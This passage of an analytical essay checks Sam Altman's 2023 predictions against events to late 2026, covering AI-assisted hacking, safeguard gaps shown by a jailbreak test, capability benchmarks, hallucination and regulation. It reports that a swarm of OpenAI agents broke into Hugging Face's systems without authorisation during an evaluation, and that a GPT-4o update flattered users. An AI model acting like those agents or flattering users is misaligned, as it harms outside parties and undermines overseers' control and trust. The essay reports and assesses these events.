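On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

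This is better evidence of added harm than anything in the record on disinformation. A familiar attack does more damage when it takes less effort, because attackers can try it on organisations that were not worth targeting before, many of which will be small and lack good security practice. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The warning shows which sectors were targeted, but not how often the attacks succeeded.

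Counts of software flaws are harder to interpret. The security firm VulnCheck found that more than 100,000 had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI (Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, 2026). The share of flaws that attackers exploit, however, stayed near 1.4%.

That steady percentage is a share of a much larger total, so the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026. AI may not have caused all of that increase, and recording a flaw also helps defenders, because the software's makers can then fix it. But fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers.

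### Developers with fewer safeguards

Some of the attackers in the British centre's account used cheap open models. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with it or cut off someone who misuses it. Small models can also be persuasive. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open-weight model that can run on a laptop and added a second model to pick its most persuasive replies. This raised the small model's effect on opinion from about 6 points to 9, which matched a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

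Safeguards also differ greatly between companies. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and American models using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. An American agency is not a neutral judge of Chinese competitors, and newer models have since replaced those it tested, but bias alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

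Altman's contrast between a careful OpenAI and less careful rivals is too simple, though. The Russian and Iranian operators used ChatGPT, and hackers used an agent from Anthropic, which also restricts misuse. Some attackers in the British account bought illicitly resold access to models, which suggests they still wanted models that companies try to protect. OpenAI also released its own open-weight models in August 2025.

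Safeguards do stop some requests. ChatGPT refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same user also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, a request that looks much more like office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use several companies' models at different stages. A user refused by one model may therefore just switch to another.

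### Verdicts on the three warnings

The disinformation warning has been **partly borne out**. Campaigns and governments have used AI to deceive, and some of their material reached large audiences. Nobody has shown that this material changed the result of an election or had much more effect than older methods would have had.

Altman's warning about cyberattacks has been **borne out**. AI has made familiar attacks cheaper and more frequent, which is enough to meet the test, although it is still uncertain how much damage AI has added.

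Altman's forecast about developers with fewer safeguards was also correct. Capable models with weak or removable safeguards are widely available, and attackers use them. But he did not warn how much misuse would involve OpenAI's own products.

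## How fast AI advanced and whether it stayed under human control

Altman told Jarvis he expected "more and more powerful systems" that were better at reasoning, and he thought society had little time to prepare for them. He gave no timetable for what AI would be able to do, but later events can show whether it improved as he expected and whether people had time to adapt.

### How capable GPT-4 was

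ABC's account made GPT-4 look somewhat better than it was. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that GPT-4's 90th-percentile result came from a comparison with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. Compared with first-time takers, GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile overall and about the 42nd on the essays. ABC also described GPT-4's score on the SAT Math test, used in US college admissions, as near-perfect, when it was 700 out of 800.

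OpenAI told ABC that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than its predecessor to give accurate information. That figure was a relative gain on the company's own test, which used questions designed to trip models up. The score rose by 19 percentage points.

### Three measures of progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one scale. Researchers can use it to compare models released years apart, even if the newer ones get nearly everything right on the older tests. Epoch AI calls a score on its own "an abstract number". For comparison, 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of June 2024, from GPT-5, released in August 2025.

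GPT-4 scores about 126 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 lists the record as 174, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That is a rise of 48 points in three years and eight months, or about 13 a year. The comparison is rough, because GPT-4's score could be from 115 to 133 and Epoch has added benchmarks since calculating it.

AI progress sped up about a year after the interview. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates the pace at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, and Epoch's September 2026 estimate was about 14. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of models that work through a problem in steps before answering.

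METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a model's time horizon as the length of task that it completes half the time. They estimate it by fitting a curve, which can be written like this:

*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)*

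Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a one-half chance of success.

GPT-4's time horizon is about four minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The increase from four minutes to 40 hours is about nine doublings, or one every four and a half months. Faisal puts the current pace at one every 3.6 months.

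The early doublings in AI time horizons probably reflect less progress than the later ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30, the range in which GPT-4 started, was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

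A time horizon of a week also does not mean that AI can do a week of anybody's job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The human completion times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project. METR's older tasks could not give reliable results above 16 hours, and the group added much longer ones in November. That update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also says in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

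In March 2023, OpenAI was reporting its model's score on a test for school-leavers. In September 2026, an unreleased OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). The problem is whether the equations for the flow of water and air always have smooth solutions in three dimensions, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for an answer since 2000. Altman said he had not expected the result so soon. He seems to have underestimated the technology at least once, although he overestimated how quickly it would change the economy.

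### Whether models became reasoning engines

Altman's "reasoning engine" remark is difficult to test because a model may have seen the answer to a problem in its training text. Nobody had published a solution to Navier–Stokes, so memory cannot explain that result. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers also used the model underlying both to solve two open problems in black hole physics before the release.

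Models do worse when nobody can quickly check the answer. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that companies improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works well in code and mathematics, where a computer can check the result, but is harder to apply to a task like choosing a research direction.

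Epoch found a similar gap when it gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of employees. In another test, models played a complex board game repeatedly, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence that they learned from experience. These are serious limits on what AI can do at work, but Altman hoped only that models would reason rather than recall, and they now do that on problems experts had failed to solve.

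### Whether hallucinations went away

Altman told Good Morning America's readers to double-check GPT-4's answers and not to use it as a main source of accurate information. He hoped later models would use the internet and their own reasoning to separate fact from fiction.

AI assistants still make factual errors even with access to the internet. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters check about 3,000 answers that four assistants, including ChatGPT, gave to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and major errors of accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20%.

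In 2023 OpenAI partly blamed hallucinations on the model reasoning instead of memorising. Its researchers later gave a different explanation. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses none, a model that is 10% sure should still guess, because answering "I don't know" earns zero. If a wrong answer lost nine points, guessing would raise a model's expected score only when it was more than 90% sure.

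OpenAI illustrated this by comparing two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, almost never declined to answer and was wrong 75% of the time. A small version of GPT-5 declined 52% of the questions and was wrong on 26%. They got nearly the same share right, 24% and 22%, so the newer model made fewer errors mainly because it guessed less. Newer models have since replaced these, and their error rates may well be lower, but Altman's advice to check the answers is still sound.

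### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an evaluation, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not authorised the attack. Altman called it OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call, Fortune reported.

Altman reassured Jarvis that AI "waits for someone to give it an input" and was "very much in human control". The first claim is still literally true of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, since people at OpenAI had started the evaluation. But in 2023 the input was usually a question, and the model stopped after answering it, whereas a person who starts an agent may have little control over what it ends up doing. The second claim was reasonable about GPT-4 but false of these agents.

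People did not lose control permanently. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the attack and introduced new security measures, Fortune reported in August. That fits Altman's remark in the video that any engineer at the company could disable the model. However, an off switch did not prevent the break-in, and it may not always be available. *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (Allen, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has predicted agents that will not be in any one place where a human can "pull the plug". No such agents were involved at Hugging Face, but Ball's prediction differs greatly from what Altman told Jarvis.

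### What Altman said elsewhere about catastrophe

Altman had sounded more worried in an interview two months before he spoke to ABC. He described the bad case as "lights out for all of us" and said it was almost impossible to overstate the importance of safety and alignment work, according to *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. But he was thinking mainly of accidental misuse and dismissed the idea that an AI "wakes up and decides to be evil", so his doubts about scheming machines in March were not new.

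A commenter on the transcript agreed that misuse would do more harm than misalignment in the short term, but warned that the short term "could be quite short". If the Hugging Face break-in marks the end of that period, it lasted about three and a half years.

In May 2023 Altman signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no probability or date, so it is no easier to score than the interview. But it shows that he thought the outcome could be worse than ABC's article suggested.

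His emphasis has varied since then. In October 2025 he was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). In August 2026 he warned that a handful of companies or people might control AI, SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reported. This was similar to his 2023 fear about which humans would be in charge.

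By September 2026 Altman was talking about the models themselves. He told Allen that they were starting to surpass people at many things, and he compared the situation to "sailing in unknown waters". He told Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, that he would pause or stop development if necessary, whatever investors wanted. But he also said that AI had "gone better than people thought it was going to go". The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* pointed out that four days after the Axios interview appeared, he was promoting the new businesses that cheap software would make possible.

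### Releasing early or pausing

The case for early release is that millions of users will try things no tester thought of, and a weak model's faults do less damage than a strong one's. Politicians and the public also find it easier to think about a system they have used than one they have only read about.

This has sometimes worked as Altman hoped. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then its main ChatGPT model, and users quickly noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. The company withdrew the update within days. But in August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility, but it added parental controls the next month. If the allegation is true, the stakes were already high when the company learned of the problem.

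The best-known objection to Altman's approach came six days after ABC published its article. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, argued that developers were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody could understand or reliably control. They wanted the companies to use the pause to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit. Altman replied that the letter missed most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed. The companies did not pause.

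If each release pushes rivals to hurry, releasing early takes away the time it is meant to give society to adapt. The record is consistent with that. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the Epoch index for about a year. Between February 2024 and about July 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times and the typical leader lasted around seven weeks, which is very little time for a school or a regulator to adapt. This pattern does not prove that OpenAI's releases caused the race, because Google and Anthropic were already building similar models.

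A six-month pause starting in March 2023 would have ended that September, before any of the main government measures existed. It would have helped only if the companies or governments had used the time to agree on something.

Altman's position has since moved somewhat closer to the letter's. Fortune reports that he now says OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible safety case, meaning an argument backed by evidence that people can monitor and control it. It also reports that he wants common standards across companies. In 2023 he argued for releasing models partly to find out what was wrong with them. He also told Allen that OpenAI would probably be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety".

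So far there has been more talk of slowing down than evidence of it. In August 2026 the release of GPT-6 Astra depended on new safety checks, and Altman said safety mattered more than "any company's momentum", ThePrint reported. OpenAI released the model in early September and GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November.

### What governments did with the time

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to tell the government about the models' training and share safety test results. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. California later passed its own law, which since January 2026 has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

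The European Union went further with its AI Act, which became law in August 2024. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Those duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine these developers under the Act until August 2026, the month after the break-in at Hugging Face.

There is still no worldwide system for managing AI risks. On 23 November 2026, more than three and a half years after Altman told Jarvis that time was limited, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

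Altman's position on regulation also changed. In May 2023 he asked senators for a new agency that would license powerful models and could revoke the licences of companies that broke the rules. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. By September 2026 he was calling for the United States and China to cooperate on safety rules. Rivals, presidents and the models had changed in the meantime, so changing his mind was not in itself a fault. But in 2025 he opposed much the same kind of check he had requested in 2023, so slow governments are not the only reason the time was wasted.

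### Verdicts on speed, control and preparation

Altman was right that AI would become much more powerful, but he gave no date, so he gets no credit for timing. Models have also become reasoning engines, as he hoped, but they still hallucinate, which is a reason to check their output.

Altman's reassurance about human control is **not borne out** for the systems of 2026. People still start the agents, but at Hugging Face they did not control what the agents did next.

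The forecast that society had limited time to respond has been **borne out**, since the break-in happened before the European Commission could fine anyone under its main rules and after the United States had dropped its own rules. But the forecast had no deadline, so it was hard to get wrong. The claim that AI would need ways to slow it down has also been **borne out**, because OpenAI halted its own training after the attack and Altman now expects safety work to set the pace. The case for early release is **partly borne out**. Early release exposed some faults while they were easy to fix, but the most alarming failure happened during OpenAI's own testing, and its victim was another company.
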